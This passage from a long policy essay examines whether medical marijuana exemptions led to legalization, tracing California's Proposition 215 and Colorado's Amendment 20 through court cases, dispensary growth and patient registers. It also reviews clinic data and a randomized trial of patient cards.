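Opponents were calling medical marijuana a trick long before 1996. *Selling Pot*, a 1993 *Reason* article by Jacob Sullum, mentions the anti-drug writer Peggy Mann, who had argued for years that medical marijuana was a red herring meant to make the drug acceptable. During the California campaign, President Clinton's drug policy director, Barry McCaffrey, called Proposition 215 a "stalking horse" for legalization. The law enforcement officials who led the opposition called it a cruel hoax that exploited compassion for the sick.

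Richard Cowan, NORML's national director, told Sullum that hundreds of thousands of legal patients would be free to describe the drug's effects without fear, and that this would transform the debate. With medical access, he said, "we're going to get legalization eventually." He thought officials resisted medical use for exactly this reason.

But other leading reformers expected something different. In the same article Zeese, who wanted legalization, made the safety-valve argument, suggesting that medical access could hurt the cause by "taking a lot of the steam out of the legalization movement," as decriminalization had done by keeping middle-class students out of jail. Three years later he supported Proposition 215 anyway. He may have changed his mind by then, or he may simply have thought patients should have the drug.

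The Harvard psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon made a third prediction, that a medical system would be unworkable because everybody would claim to have a backache and doctors would not want to act as gatekeepers. He concluded that legalization was the best way to achieve medical access, whereas opponents feared that medical access would lead to legalization. The reformers disagreed in 1993 about what an exemption would do, so they could hardly have been following a common plan.

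Many supporters had no interest in legalization. Randall pointed out that it is illegal to have Valium without a prescription and saw no reason why marijuana should be different. In a 1991 survey that Grossman cites, more than 44 percent of cancer specialists said they had recommended smoked marijuana to at least one chemotherapy patient. Richard Brookhiser, a conservative journalist who had smoked marijuana during his own cancer treatment, defended medical use as a matter of limited government.

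The election result supports the same conclusion. Proposition 215 received 55.6 percent of the vote when polls showed that less than 25 percent of Californians favored recreational legalization. If voters resembled the people polled, more than half of the yes votes came from people who did not favor recreational legalization, even if everyone who favored it voted yes.

A similar dispute arose during Prohibition. New York physicians formed a group to fight federal limits on how much alcohol doctors could prescribe, and radical prohibitionists considered such advocacy a way to undermine the whole ban. Yet some of the group's founding members were fervent prohibitionists themselves and insisted that it stay out of the campaign for repeal.

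Some people, including Grinspoon, had real motives for wanting both medical access and full legalization. He published a book in favor of legalization in 1971. He also had a young son with leukemia, who was violently sick for hours after each dose of chemotherapy until he tried smoking marijuana beforehand.

### What intent can prove

If Stroup meant exactly what he told the student newspaper, his plan got a fairly extensive trial. About thirty states passed laws recognizing marijuana's actual or potential medical value between 1978 and 1982, and the total reached 34 by the end of the 1980s. Over the same period, support for legalization fell from 28 percent in 1977 to about 16 percent in the late 1980s, according to the Gallup figures in Reason. Most of these laws gave patients no marijuana, so they are weak evidence of what a working exemption would do. But they do show that reformers could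 get medical laws passed to improve the drug's reputation and still lose public support.

Imler and many voters wanted a strictly medical system, but they helped pass the law under which Peron reopened his club. If clubs like that one made marijuana seem ordinary to other Californians, Imler contributed to legalization too.

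## Case histories of California and Colorado

California and Colorado started with very different exemptions. California's 1996 law covered any illness and set up no patient register. Colorado's 2000 law had a fixed list of conditions, a state register and a limit on how much a patient could hold. Yet by the end of 2009 both states had hundreds of marijuana storefronts, and both later legalized adult use, Colorado in 2012 and California in 2016. The people who drafted the exemptions were only partly responsible for this. Doctors, sellers, judges and officials also contributed, mostly by changing who could supply the drug rather than who could use it.

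### Proposition 215

*Reefer Madness* (Annas, 1997), published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, examines the wording of California's measure. Patients could possess and grow marijuana if a doctor had recommended it for one of eight named conditions, including cancer, AIDS, migraine and chronic pain, or for "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief." That last clause made the list almost irrelevant. The recommendation could be oral, and the measure set no limit on quantity and no minimum age. The drafters had therefore written broad eligibility into the text that voters approved. Annas thought the measure would have caused much less concern if it had covered only terminal illnesses such as cancer and AIDS.

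Proposition 215 did far less about supply. It protected possession and growing but left the ban on buying and selling in place. A patient who was too ill to grow cannabis could rely on a primary caregiver, someone who had consistently taken responsibility for the patient's housing, health or safety. The proposition also encouraged the state and federal governments to work out a distribution plan, but they did not.

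On the same day, Arizona voters passed a broader measure that let doctors prescribe any Schedule I drug. In April 1997, Arizona's legislature effectively repealed the measure by limiting it to drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration. California's legislature could not do the same to Proposition 215. The state constitution bars legislators from amending a voter initiative without voter approval unless the initiative allows it, and Proposition 215 did not.

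### Federal threats against doctors

The federal government responded on December 30, 1996, at a White House press conference. McCaffrey, the drug policy director, showed a slide of supposed medical uses that included writer's cramp and recalling forgotten memories, and called the whole thing "a Cheech and Chong show," after the stoner comedians. Attorney General Janet Reno warned that doctors who recommended marijuana could lose their federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs and be excluded from Medicare and Medicaid.

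This seriously threatened the exemption, because patients needed a doctor's recommendation to qualify. California physicians sued, arguing that the government was violating their freedom of speech. In April 1997 a federal judge, Fern Smith, temporarily barred the government from carrying out its threats. Another judge made the order permanent in 2000, a federal appeals court upheld it in *Conant v. Walters* in 2002, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

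The ruling protected doctors who recommended cannabis, but it did not cover supplying the drug. Annas explained at the time of the first order that a doctor who deliberately helped a patient break federal drug law could still be prosecuted, but the government would have to prove more than a recommendation. He thought it should at least have to show that the doctor had identified a source. Doctors therefore had good reason to sign the form and then take no part in obtaining the cannabis.

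*Conant* left the decision to individual doctors, with only the state medical board to discipline them, though it did not change who qualified under state law. Even if most doctors were cautious, this made little difference, because a patient needed only one willing doctor. Stern and DiFonzo report that by the late 2000s, some doctors' willingness to sign recommendations had produced a large and diverse clientele, including people with no diagnosed condition.

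### Collectives and storefronts

Cannabis clubs first sought protection under the caregiver clause by having each customer name the club as primary caregiver. In December 1997 a state appeals court rejected this argument in a case against Dennis Peron's San Francisco club. The California Supreme Court took a similar view in *People v. Mentch* (2008), holding that a caregiver must have looked after the patient in ways other than providing marijuana. A federal court also barred the Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative from distributing the drug, and the group turned to issuing identification cards and running self-help services.

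By the time of *Mentch*, legislators had opened another route. Senate Bill 420, a 2003 statute, created optional identification cards and protected patients and caregivers who grew marijuana collectively or cooperatively. It did not authorize anyone to grow or distribute for profit or mention shops, but sellers set up storefronts as collectives, which a customer could join by signing a form at the counter. In 2008 the state attorney general issued guidelines accepting that a properly organized collective could lawfully run a storefront.

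Senate Bill 420 also limited patients to eight ounces of dried marijuana and six mature plants, unless a doctor or local government allowed more. In 2010 the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Kelly* that the legislature could not impose these limits on patients who relied on Proposition 215, because doing so amended a voter initiative. The legislature could therefore make supply easier, but it could not reduce the protections that voters had given patients.

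Nobody knows how many dispensaries opened in California. *Regulating compassion*, a 2008 paper on Canadian policy, puts the total at over 250, serving more than 200,000 patients. Stern and DiFonzo, relying on a 2007 television report, count 400 in southern California alone. *It can't hurt to ask*, a later Canadian paper, gives over 1,000 dispensaries and 250,000 patients. These figures cannot all be right, but California had no compulsory register of patients or shops to check them against. Oakland regulated its dispensaries through local ordinances. Los Angeles County still had no comprehensive list of its dispensaries years later, and *Online Methods for Locating Medical Marijuana Dispensaries* describes researchers searching the internet for them.

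Federal agents kept raiding dispensaries in these years, closing ten in Los Angeles in July 2007 and seizing marijuana from four in San Diego in August 2008. The raids ruined individual operators, but dispensaries opened faster than agents could close them.

### Propositions 19 and 64

Richard Lee ran a dispensary and a cannabis trade school in Oakland. He was the main backer of Proposition 19, which would have let adults possess an ounce of marijuana and grow a small plot, and let each city or county decide whether to license sales. It lost in November 2010, with 46.5 percent in favor.

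Lee's campaign to legalize adult use is a good example of policy feedback, since a business that the exemption had made possible was paying for it. But many growers feared that legal competition would drive down their prices, and Humboldt, Mendocino and Trinity counties, where growers supplied much of the state's marijuana, all voted no.

Users also had less to gain from Proposition 19 than they would have in most states. They could already get a doctor's recommendation for almost any complaint, and a month before the vote Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed a law that cut the penalty for possessing an ounce to a fine of at most $100. This fits the safety-valve explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the measure would probably have struggled anyway. The vote took place in a midterm election, when fewer young people vote, and the US attorney general had promised to keep enforcing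 federal law.

No adult-use measure reached the California ballot again until 2016. In 2015 the legislature finally passed a licensing system for medical growers, testers and shops. Proposition 64, the 2016 measure, kept the agency that this law had created and also put it in charge of adult-use sales. It passed with 57 percent of the vote. Its largest donor was the technology investor Sean Parker, not a cannabis company.

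State regulators began licensing medical and recreational shops at the same time, in January 2018. Californians had therefore voted for legalization before any state-licensed medical shop opened, although some cities had licensed their own. If experience with the medical market persuaded them, that market was still the loosely regulated one that legislators had just decided to replace.

### Amendment 20 and its fixed list

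Colorado was already fairly tolerant of marijuana when its voters approved a medical exemption in 2000, with 54 percent of the vote. In 1975 it had replaced criminal punishment for possessing less than an ounce with a $100 fine, according to Dills, Goffard and Miron (2016), who reviewed the first four legalizations for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

The State of Colorado's *Amendment 20* (2000) was stricter than California's law. To qualify, a patient had to have cancer, glaucoma or HIV, or a chronic or debilitating condition that caused wasting, severe pain, severe nausea, seizures or persistent muscle spasms. Patients could hold up to two ounces and six plants, only three of them mature. They applied to a state agency for a card and renewed it every year. Those under 18 needed two doctors and their parents' written consent.

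But no test can confirm or rule out severe pain, so a doctor must rely largely on what the patient reports. The health department could not question the doctor's judgment. It could refuse a card only if the application was incomplete or false, failed to name a listed condition, or came from a doctor without a Colorado license. If officials took longer than 35 days, the application was automatically approved. By the end of January 2009, the department had received 6,369 new applications and denied 36, according to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Medical Marijuana Registry Program Update* (2009).

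The department could also add conditions to the list. It received petitions for Parkinson's disease, asthma, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and denied all four for lack of scientific evidence. The exemption widened even though the list stayed as the voters had approved it.

Amendment 20 did not provide for shops. The official guide mailed to voters said that distributing marijuana would still be illegal. Patients could grow their own or name a primary caregiver, defined as someone with "significant responsibility for managing the well-being of a patient." For years few people took part. State officials had expected 700 applicants in the first twelve months, but after seven months only 99 people had registered, according to the Aurora Sentinel's *Medical Marijuana Program Less Popular Than Anticipated* (2002).

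### The dispute over caregivers

In 2004 Colorado's health department limited each caregiver to five patients. The limit made dispensaries impractical, and the Denver weekly Westword credited it with deterring growth. In 2007 Damien LaGoy, who used marijuana for nausea caused by his AIDS and hepatitis C drugs, asked the state to register Daniel Pope as his caregiver. Officials refused because Pope already had five patients.

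Sensible Colorado, an advocacy group, took up the case. Its lawyers argued that officials had broken the state's open-meetings law by adopting the limit in private, according to the Colorado Independent's *Medical Marijuana Patient Limit Overturned*. Judge Larry Naves suspended the limit in July 2007 and overturned it in November. The Rocky Mountain News' *Medical Marijuana Access Eases* (2007) reports that his ruling endorsed a settlement between LaGoy's lawyers and the department. Colorado's limit on caregivers was thus overturned on procedural grounds, without a decision on whether a shop could be a caregiver.

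Sensible Colorado says this victory helped make storefront dispensaries possible. It probably removed an obstacle by letting caregivers serve as many patients as they liked, but the state had only 4,720 cardholders at the end of 2008, more than a year later. Few people were ready to open a shop while federal agents were still raiding dispensaries elsewhere.

In July 2009 the department tried to restore the five-patient limit, this time by asking the state Board of Health to adopt it at a public hearing. The board refused after about twelve hours of testimony and deliberation, and the hundred or so people still in the room applauded (Slevin 2009, *Health Board Nixes Change To Colorado Pot Use*, Associated Press).

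The board also made a small change to the definition of a caregiver that had large effects. Westword's *Everything you wanted to know about recent medical-marijuana developments* explains that a caregiver previously had to provide marijuana and also help with a patient's daily life or medical care. Under the new rule, providing marijuana was enough. Many shops had required customers to register someone there as their caregiver before buying, but most now assumed that a customer made them a caregiver just by buying from them.

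In October the Colorado Court of Appeals rejected that assumption. Police had found 44 plants in the basement of Stacy Clendenin, who said she was growing for patients, some of whom she had never met. In *People v. Clendenin*, Hawthorne (2009) wrote for the court that a caregiver must do more than supply marijuana, because otherwise anyone who sold to a patient would be a caregiver and the definition would serve no purpose. He relied on *Mentch* and on the voter guide's statement that distribution would remain illegal.

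Another judge on the panel, Loeb, agreed but pointed out that every patient or caregiver first had to get marijuana from somebody, and that Amendment 20 did not protect that supplier. He wrote that the situation "cries out for legislative action."

The Board of Health held an emergency meeting and deleted its July definition. Naves then reversed the deletion, finding that the board had ignored patients' needs and broken the open-meetings law, according to 5280's *Keeping Up with the State's Medical Marijuana Law*. The shops stayed open. An appeals court had rejected the legal theory behind them, but neither the board nor the health department had succeeded in putting that ruling into a regulation.

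### The effect of the 2009 memo

On October 19, 2009, ten days before the *Clendenin* decision, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden told federal prosecutors not to spend resources on people who were clearly complying with state medical marijuana laws. The number of valid medical marijuana cards in Colorado rose from 4,720 at the end of 2008 to 41,039 at the end of 2009 and 116,198 at the end of 2010. It reached 128,698 in June 2011, about one Coloradan in 40, before falling to 82,089 by the end of that year.

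The Media Awareness Project's *Growing Pains* (2010), a reposted newspaper article, quotes the state's chief medical officer, Ned Calonge, who called 2009 a "perfect storm." He blamed the memo, the Board of Health's refusal to limit caregivers, and Attorney General Eric Holder's announcement early in the year that federal raids on dispensaries would stop. The department's updates give a running total of applications, so we can partly separate these events. The table uses the totals for January, June, July, and September through December 2009, and for January 2010.

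| Period | New applications per month | Events |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 to January 2009 | 69 | Five-patient limit from 2004 to 2007 |
| February to June 2009 | 885 | Holder announces an end to raids |
| July 2009 | 2,307 | Health board rejects the limit on July 20 |
| August and September 2009 | 3,295 | Looser definition of caregiver takes effect |
| October 2009 | 4,485 | Ogden memo on October 19, *Clendenin* on October 29 |
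| November 2009 | 9,438 | Naves restores the looser definition |
| December 2009 | 10,155 | |
| January 2010 | 11,700 | |

The rush began before the memo. In October, applications were already arriving at about five times the spring rate, and the memo came too late in the month to explain much of the total. But applications more than doubled in November, a bigger jump than the trend since July would suggest, so the memo seems to have sped up growth that Holder's announcement and the board's decision had started. It can't explain all of November's increase, since every new shop was also recruiting customers. Calonge complained that dispensaries were offering in advertisements to pay people's medical bills and registration fees.

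By the end of 2009 Colorado had more than 900 dispensaries, according to law enforcement figures that Dills and colleagues cite. The memo applied equally to every state with an exemption, but Colorado's rules on caregivers help explain why sellers there could respond so quickly.

Doctors had to cooperate too, but only a few were needed. *Audit Questions Fees, Physician Oversight in Medical Marijuana Program* (Hood, 2013) describes a state audit of the register when it had about 108,000 patients. Of the some 903 doctors who had made recommendations, twelve accounted for half the patients. One had more than 8,400, while a typical family doctor has about 2,300 patients in total. "The system relies on doctors making only appropriate recommendations," an auditor told the Durango Herald.

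### Licensed shops and Amendment 64

The Colorado General Assembly had mostly left medical cannabis alone until it passed *House Bill 10-1284* (2010). The law created licensed "medical marijuana centers" and stated that a center is not a primary caregiver, so shops no longer had to pose as their customers' caregivers. It also restored the limit of five patients per caregiver, which patients' advocates had defeated in 2007 and again in 2009.

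The law put the state's Department of Revenue in charge. NORML's *Colorado* (2010) lists its main requirements. Owners had to pass criminal background checks and obtain state and local approval. Shops had to be at least 1,000 feet from a school or daycare, and their operators had to oversee the growing of at least 70 percent of what they sold. The state temporarily stopped new dispensaries from opening, and towns could ban dispensaries. Nearly half of Colorado's county jurisdictions still did not allow them in 2013.

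Legislators tightened Colorado's medical cannabis system and made it far more secure. According to the 2000 voter guide, distribution would remain illegal, but ten years later the state was licensing it. Licensing was probably the largest legal change in Colorado between the exemption and full legalization, and legislators presented it as a way to bring a disorderly trade under control.

After further rules on shops took effect in July 2011, the register lost 26,106 patients in three months, according to MJBizDaily's *Latest Colorado Stats* (2011). The trade publication thought the rules explained some of the fall but called the overall reasons unclear. Many people may have let their cards lapse. A card lasted one year, and the renewal rate in early 2009 was only 57 percent, so if many new patients joined in 2010, many would leave in 2011.

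In November 2012 Colorado voters passed Amendment 64 with 55 percent of the vote. It let adults aged 21 and over possess an ounce and grow six plants, and it required the legislature to tax wholesale sales and give the first $40 million a year to school construction. The drafters built on the medical system. The constitutional text, the State of Colorado's *Personal use and regulation of marijuana*, made the Department of Revenue the regulator, capped application fees at $500 for existing medical businesses and $5,000 for newcomers, and favored applicants with a good record under the medical code.

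*Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Opioid Prescribing and Opioid-Related Hospital Visits* notes that when Colorado began recreational licensing in January 2014, only existing medical dispensaries could apply for the first nine months. This head start gave medical dispensaries less reason to oppose legalization.

### Evidence about cause

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exemption | 1996, 56 percent in favor | 2000, 54 percent in favor |
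| Eligibility | Any illness that marijuana relieves | Fixed list, including severe pain |
| Patient register | None at first, optional under the 2003 law | From 2001 |
| Legal basis that shops claimed | Patient collectives | Caregivers with unlimited patients |
| Law licensing medical shops statewide | 2015, first licenses in 2018 | 2010 |
| Adult-use measure that failed | 2010, 46.5 percent in favor | 2006, 42 percent in favor |
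| Adult-use measure that passed | 2016, 57 percent in favor | 2012, 55 percent in favor |

Colorado is unusually clear evidence that supply rules and enforcement can widen an exemption by themselves. Its list of conditions did not change between 2008 and 2010, but the number of patients was about 25 times higher by the end of that period. Leaving pain off the list would have helped keep the exemption narrow, though it is hard to say how much. At the end of 2010, 94 percent of patients reported severe pain, and about 6,500 did not. Some of the people in pain also had another listed condition, so without pain on the list the register would have held between 6,500 and 47,500 people. Even this range assumes that nobody would have reported nausea or muscle spasms instead, which are also hard for a doctor to verify.

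It is much harder to show that the wider exemptions led to legalization. Colorado offers better evidence of that than California. By 2012 its voters had lived with licensed shops for two years, and the drafters of Amendment 64 could point to an existing regulator rather than promise a new one. In March 2013 state auditors found numerous failings in that regulator, according to MJBizDaily's *Audit Could Lead to Increased Oversight of Medical Cannabis Industry in Colorado* (2013). The findings came four months after the election, too late to put voters off.

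However, Washington State legalized on the same day as Colorado, with 56 percent in favor, and it had no state-licensed medical shops. Its governor had vetoed most of a bill to license them the year before. California later legalized before it had state-licensed shops, too. A licensed medical market may make an adult-use law easier to write and run, but voters evidently do not need to see one before they approve legalization.

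The demand for legalization in Colorado also predates the boom in medical shops. In 2005, Denver voters approved a city measure to let adults possess an ounce of marijuana. The next year, activists put Amendment 44 on the ballot to do the same statewide, but voters rejected it. Some of the same people led the 2012 campaign, which promised to regulate marijuana like alcohol rather than like a medicine.

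Comparing each state's failed and successful legalization votes gives a rough test of whether dispensaries changed minds. Colorado went from almost no dispensaries in 2006 to hundreds in 2012, while California already had hundreds at the time of its failed vote. If seeing dispensaries made people more favorable to legalization, support should have grown faster in Colorado. Over six years, it rose by 13 points there and by about 11 in California. In Gallup's polls, national support rose by 12 points between 2005 and 2012 and by 14 between 2010 and 2016, so Colorado's increase was slightly larger than the country's and California's was slightly smaller.

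A gap of a few points might have mattered in a close election, but it could easily have other causes. Amendment 44 covered only possession, whereas Amendment 64 also set up a legal market. Both failed measures were on midterm ballots, and both successful ones were on the ballot in presidential years, when turnout is higher. Turnout can't be the whole explanation, because Oregon rejected adult-use legalization in the 2012 presidential election and approved it in the 2014 midterm.

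Dills and colleagues found that marijuana use in Colorado had been rising modestly for several years before dispensaries spread in 2009, and that it kept rising at about the same pace afterward. They suggest that rising use may have led to legalization rather than the reverse. This is a version of the common-cause explanation, but the steady trend might also have reassured voters who had expected dispensaries to cause a surge in use.

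The dates also fit a common cause fairly well. California took 20 years to get from a medical exemption to adult use and Colorado took 12, even though California's exemption was looser and its dispensaries spread earlier. The two states legalized adult use only four years apart, around the time national support for legalization passed 50 percent.

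## Patient records and trials

Colorado's register grew about 25-fold in two years, but the number of cards does not show who held them or why. Doctors' interviews, clinic databases and state registers are more informative, but they share a weakness, because people needed an eligible condition to get a card and so had a reason to report one.

### Applicants and clinic patients

An early large sample comes from California, where almost any complaint could qualify. Thomas O'Connell, a doctor in private practice in Oakland, interviewed 4,117 people who applied for a recommendation between November 2001 and June 2007. *Long term marijuana users seeking medical cannabis in California (2001–2007)* (O'Connell and Bou-Matar, 2007) reports that 77 percent were men and the median age was 32. Of the 3,038 applicants who answered questions about their first use of marijuana, 88 percent had tried it before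 age 19. Almost 90 percent of current users took it daily or nearly so. Only 3 percent of applicants were retired, compared with 17 percent of Americans.

These figures fit the idea that regular users were buying legal protection. O'Connell and Bou-Matar instead think that most applicants had used marijuana since their youth to relieve anxiety and other emotional symptoms, and noticed only later that it eased physical ones too. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because O'Connell had to infer motives from what people remembered, and the applicants had chosen his practice. But long prior use is poor evidence of a pretext, because while marijuana was illegal, hardly anyone could discover that it helped them without breaking the law.

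A later and much larger sample looks more like ordinary patients. *Medical cannabis use in the United States* (Mahabir, Merchant and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the records of 61,379 adults who sought certification at 33 clinics in 12 states between November 2018 and March 2020. CB2 Insights owned the clinics and employed the researchers. Patients had to bring medical records or a letter from another doctor. Their average age was 45.5, and 55 percent were men. The most common main conditions were chronic pain (38.8 percent), anxiety (13.5 percent) and post-traumatic stress disorder, or PTSD (8.4 percent).

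A third of these patients said they had never used cannabis before, so they were probably not recreational users looking for a medical excuse. But 56 percent took no prescription medication, and about a quarter reported no medication or other treatment, not even exercise or massage. Many of them were probably not very ill, but the records do not measure severity.

If eligibility rules affect what patients and doctors write down, the same chain of clinics should record different illnesses in different states. *Comparing medical cannabis use in 5 US states* (Mahabir, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for 53,963 of the patients. The table shows the share who gave each condition as their main reason for seeking cannabis.

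| State | Who could qualify | Chronic pain | Anxiety | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Short list, plus any condition a doctor accepts | 19.4% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| Maine | Anyone a doctor thinks would benefit | 35.9% | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Maryland | Short list, plus other severe conditions that resist treatment | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.2% |
| Colorado | Fixed list, plus anything treatable with opioids | 78.7% | Under 0.1% | 2.8% |
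| Connecticut | Long fixed list, without anxiety or general chronic pain | 1.6% | 0.3% | 70.4% |

Insomnia shows the same pattern. It was the main condition of 1,811 patients in Massachusetts, one in Colorado and none in Connecticut. Insomnia rates cannot differ that much between states, so the rules clearly affect the records. It is less clear whether people with insomnia in Colorado stayed away or reported pain instead.

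Connecticut offers some evidence that patients reported whichever of their conditions qualified. Almost nobody there gave anxiety as the main condition, but 58 percent listed it as another condition for which they wanted cannabis. Patients could have done this without lying, since a person with several complaints will naturally put the eligible one first. All the Connecticut patients came from a single clinic in Hartford, and Mahabir and colleagues suggest that a nearby military base may explain the PTSD figure. A base could account for a lot of PTSD, but it would not explain why so few patients gave chronic pain as their main condition when 25 percent listed it as a secondary one.

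### State registers

State registers cover far more people than any clinic chain. Boehnke, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Qualifying Conditions Of Medical Cannabis License Holders In The United States*, obtained patient numbers from 20 states and Washington, D.C., and data on conditions from 15 states. Chronic pain made up 64.5 percent of the conditions that patients reported in 2016. (A patient could report several, so this is a share of conditions, not of people.)

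The researchers compared the registers with a 2017 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The review found substantial or conclusive evidence that cannabis helps with chronic pain, nausea from chemotherapy, and muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. These three conditions accounted for 84.6 percent of reported conditions in 2016.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that most patients had a sound medical reason. It measures how good the evidence is for cannabis as a treatment for the condition on the form, not how badly the patient suffered or whether cannabis helped. Chronic pain makes up about three-quarters of the figure and affects roughly 100 million Americans, so it would be the most common condition listed whether or not patients were candid. Boehnke and colleagues also note that people with an ineligible illness may have registered under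 pain.

Stricter programs had far fewer patients. The 2019 paper calls a law "medicalized" if it has more than one of several clinical requirements, such as physician training, product testing or an established doctor-patient relationship. In 2016, six states with such laws had 31,168 patients, while eight states with looser laws had 573,127 despite having fewer residents in total. Pain made up 32.2 percent of reported conditions in the stricter group and 66.7 percent in the looser one. Some of the stricter programs had only recently opened, so the gap in patient numbers overstates the rules' effect.

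Five of the six states with strict rules (Delaware, Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York) had still legalized adult use by the end of 2023, while New Hampshire had not. A state evidently did not need many cardholders to legalize, though these five could learn from states that had many.

The registers also show exemptions widening to conditions with weaker evidence. The same team's *U.S. Trends in Registration for Medical Cannabis and Reasons for Use* (2022) reports that patient numbers rose from 678,408 in 2016 to almost 3 million in 2020, while the share of conditions with strong evidence fell to 68.2 percent. *Trends in U.S. Medical Cannabis Registrations, Authorizing Clinicians, and Reasons for Use* (Boehnke, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2022 there were 4.1 million patients, the share with strong evidence was 53.8 percent, and chronic pain's share had dropped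 to 48.4 percent.

Reports of anxiety rose from 5,067 in 2020 to 274,556 in 2022, probably in part because large programs such as Pennsylvania's had begun to accept it as a qualifying condition. Some of the change is an artifact of the data, because different states reported in different years and some put many patients under vague headings such as "all other conditions."

### High-volume doctors

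Colorado's medical cannabis recommendations were still concentrated among a few clinicians in 2021, years after the 2013 state audit and the start of adult-use sales. Boehnke and colleagues report that 326 clinicians recommended cannabis that year, 221 of them for 20 patients or fewer and 25 for at least 1,000.

The three busiest clinicians wrote 6,538, 6,340 and 6,170 recommendations, or about 25 each per working day. The 25 high-volume clinicians together must have written at least 41,000, which is almost half the number of patients on the register.

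Many physicians have little training in cannabis and are uncomfortable with patients who use it, so patients may end up with the few who specialize. Seeing many applicants therefore doesn't prove that a doctor practices bad medicine, but a doctor who sees 25 a day has little time to question a claim of severe pain.

Comparable figures for other states are scarce. According to the 2024 paper, there were 7.7 authorizing clinicians per 1,000 patients nationally, ranging from 0.8 in Oklahoma to 109 in Mississippi, whose program had just opened. These averages can hide a heavy concentration of patients among a few doctors, because a doctor with one patient counts as much as a doctor with 6,000.

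### A randomized trial of patient cards

Patient registers cannot show how a medical cannabis card affects the person who gets it, because people who apply differ from people who don't. For *Effect of Medical Marijuana Card Ownership on Pain, Insomnia, and Affective Disorder* (2022), Gilman, Schuster and colleagues recruited adults in the Boston area who wanted cannabis for pain, insomnia, anxiety or depression. To make the groups comparable, they randomly chose who could get a card at once and who had to wait 12 weeks.

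Participants chose their own products and doses and paid for them, as ordinary patients do. The researchers excluded daily users and anyone who already had cannabis use disorder, a diagnosis that requires at least two of eleven symptoms, such as craving or continued use despite problems.

The analysis covered 105 people with cards and 81 waiting for one. The cardholders used cannabis considerably more often. Among people who wanted cannabis for insomnia, cardholders improved by about 2.9 points more on a 24-point scale. Cards made no significant difference to pain, anxiety or depression. Over the 12 weeks, 17.1 percent of cardholders developed cannabis use disorder, compared with 8.6 percent of the waiting group, and most cases were mild. Among people who wanted cannabis for anxiety or depression, the rates were 28.3 percent for cardholders and 10.8 percent for the waiting group.

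Nobody received a placebo, so participants' hopes should have made cannabis look more effective than it was. This makes the lack of benefit for pain more convincing. But only 61 participants had sought treatment for pain, their pain was fairly mild to begin with, and 12 weeks is a short time. The trial casts some doubt on whether the pain patients in state registers were getting effective treatment, but not on their sincerity, since people can honestly take a remedy that doesn't work.

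The trial also shows something about access. Of the 173 people who were free to get a card at once, 53 never got one, which the researchers attribute to cost and paperwork. Even in Massachusetts, where doctors could approve any condition, the medical system put off a good many people who were not heavy users. (The main analysis left these 53 out, which could have biased it, but an adjustment for the dropouts gave nearly identical results.)

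Those who got cards used more cannabis than the waiting group, although any adult in Massachusetts could legally possess it since 2016. A card may therefore encourage use even where people don't need one to avoid arrest. However, people who had agreed to wait for a card may also have put off using cannabis, which would exaggerate the difference.

*Development of cannabis use disorder in medical cannabis users* (Cooke, Potter and colleagues, 2023) followed 163 of the participants for nine more months. Only 36.5 percent of the delayed group ever got a card, but 74.6 percent used cannabis at least weekly for a month or more. Most of that group evidently felt they could try to treat their symptoms without joining the medical program. At the end of the year, 11.7 percent of all participants had cannabis use disorder.

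### Enrollment after adult-use sales began

If cards mainly provided legal protection, people should have given them up once any adult could buy cannabis. In most places, many did. Boehnke and colleagues report that Oregon's register shrank from 78,045 patients in 2015 to 59,137 in 2017. In their 2024 paper, they found that enrollment fell between 2020 and 2022 in 13 of 15 jurisdictions with adult-use shops, all except Maine and Massachusetts.

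Arizona had the steepest fall, from 295,295 patients to 129,836, after its adult-use law took effect. In jurisdictions with only medical shops, enrollment rose from 207 to 301 per 10,000 residents. *Reasonable access* reports a similar decline in Canada, where the number of patients registered with licensed producers fell from 345,520 in 2018, the year of adult-use legalization, to 264,686 in 2021, although licenses to grow cannabis for medical use increased.

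The registers do not record why people left. Some may have been recreational users who no longer needed a medical excuse, but a person with arthritis also has good reason to skip the fee and the doctor's appointment once shops sell to everyone.

The people who stayed were not necessarily the sickest, either. *Prevalence of Medical Cannabis Use and Associated Health Conditions* notes that in Washington State, a doctor's authorization still let people buy more per visit and grow plants at home. Heavy recreational users would also value these benefits.

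Arizona's figures show that more than half of its cardholders let their cards lapse within two years of gaining another legal source. This counts somewhat against the safety-valve explanation. Patients could already buy cannabis legally, but full legalization saved them money and trouble, so they had some reason to vote for it.

### Medical use without a card

People's stated reasons for using cannabis are a better test of motive once they no longer need a medical reason to use it legally. Ageze, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *Medicinal and combined medicinal/recreational cannabis use in California*, surveyed 4,020 current users online in the winter of 2022–23, six years after Proposition 64 legalized adult use. Eighteen percent said they used cannabis only medicinally, 43 percent both medicinally and recreationally, and 39 percent only recreationally. Among the purely medicinal users,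 62 percent used it for pain, 57 percent for sleep and 53 percent for anxiety. Only a third of the people who reported any medicinal use held a patient card.

These respondents did not need a medical reason to avoid arrest, yet 61 percent described at least some of their use as medicinal. *Prevalence of Cannabis Use Disorder and Reasons for Use Among Adults* cites a similar figure, 67 percent, for primary care patients who used cannabis in a state with legal adult use. So most people who gave medical reasons under the exemptions probably did not invent them to get a card.

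People also use cannabis medically where the law doesn't allow it. *Prevalence and self-reported reasons of cannabis use for medical purposes* (Leung, Chan and colleagues, 2022) drew on a 2018 survey of 27,169 people in the United States and Canada. In states with no legal market, 23 percent had at some time used cannabis to manage a symptom, compared with 25 percent in states with only a medical market and 34 percent in states with legal adult use. The small gap between the first two figures suggests that exemptions mostly gave legal protection to people who would have used cannabis medically anyway.

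But people use the word "medicinal" loosely. In the California survey, 42 percent of those who called their use purely medicinal also wanted to feel high, as did 75 percent of those who reported both kinds of use. About half of the first group and three-quarters of the second used cannabis to relieve stress. Dennis Peron would have counted all of this as medicine, but most people who drink a beer to unwind after work don't call it treatment.

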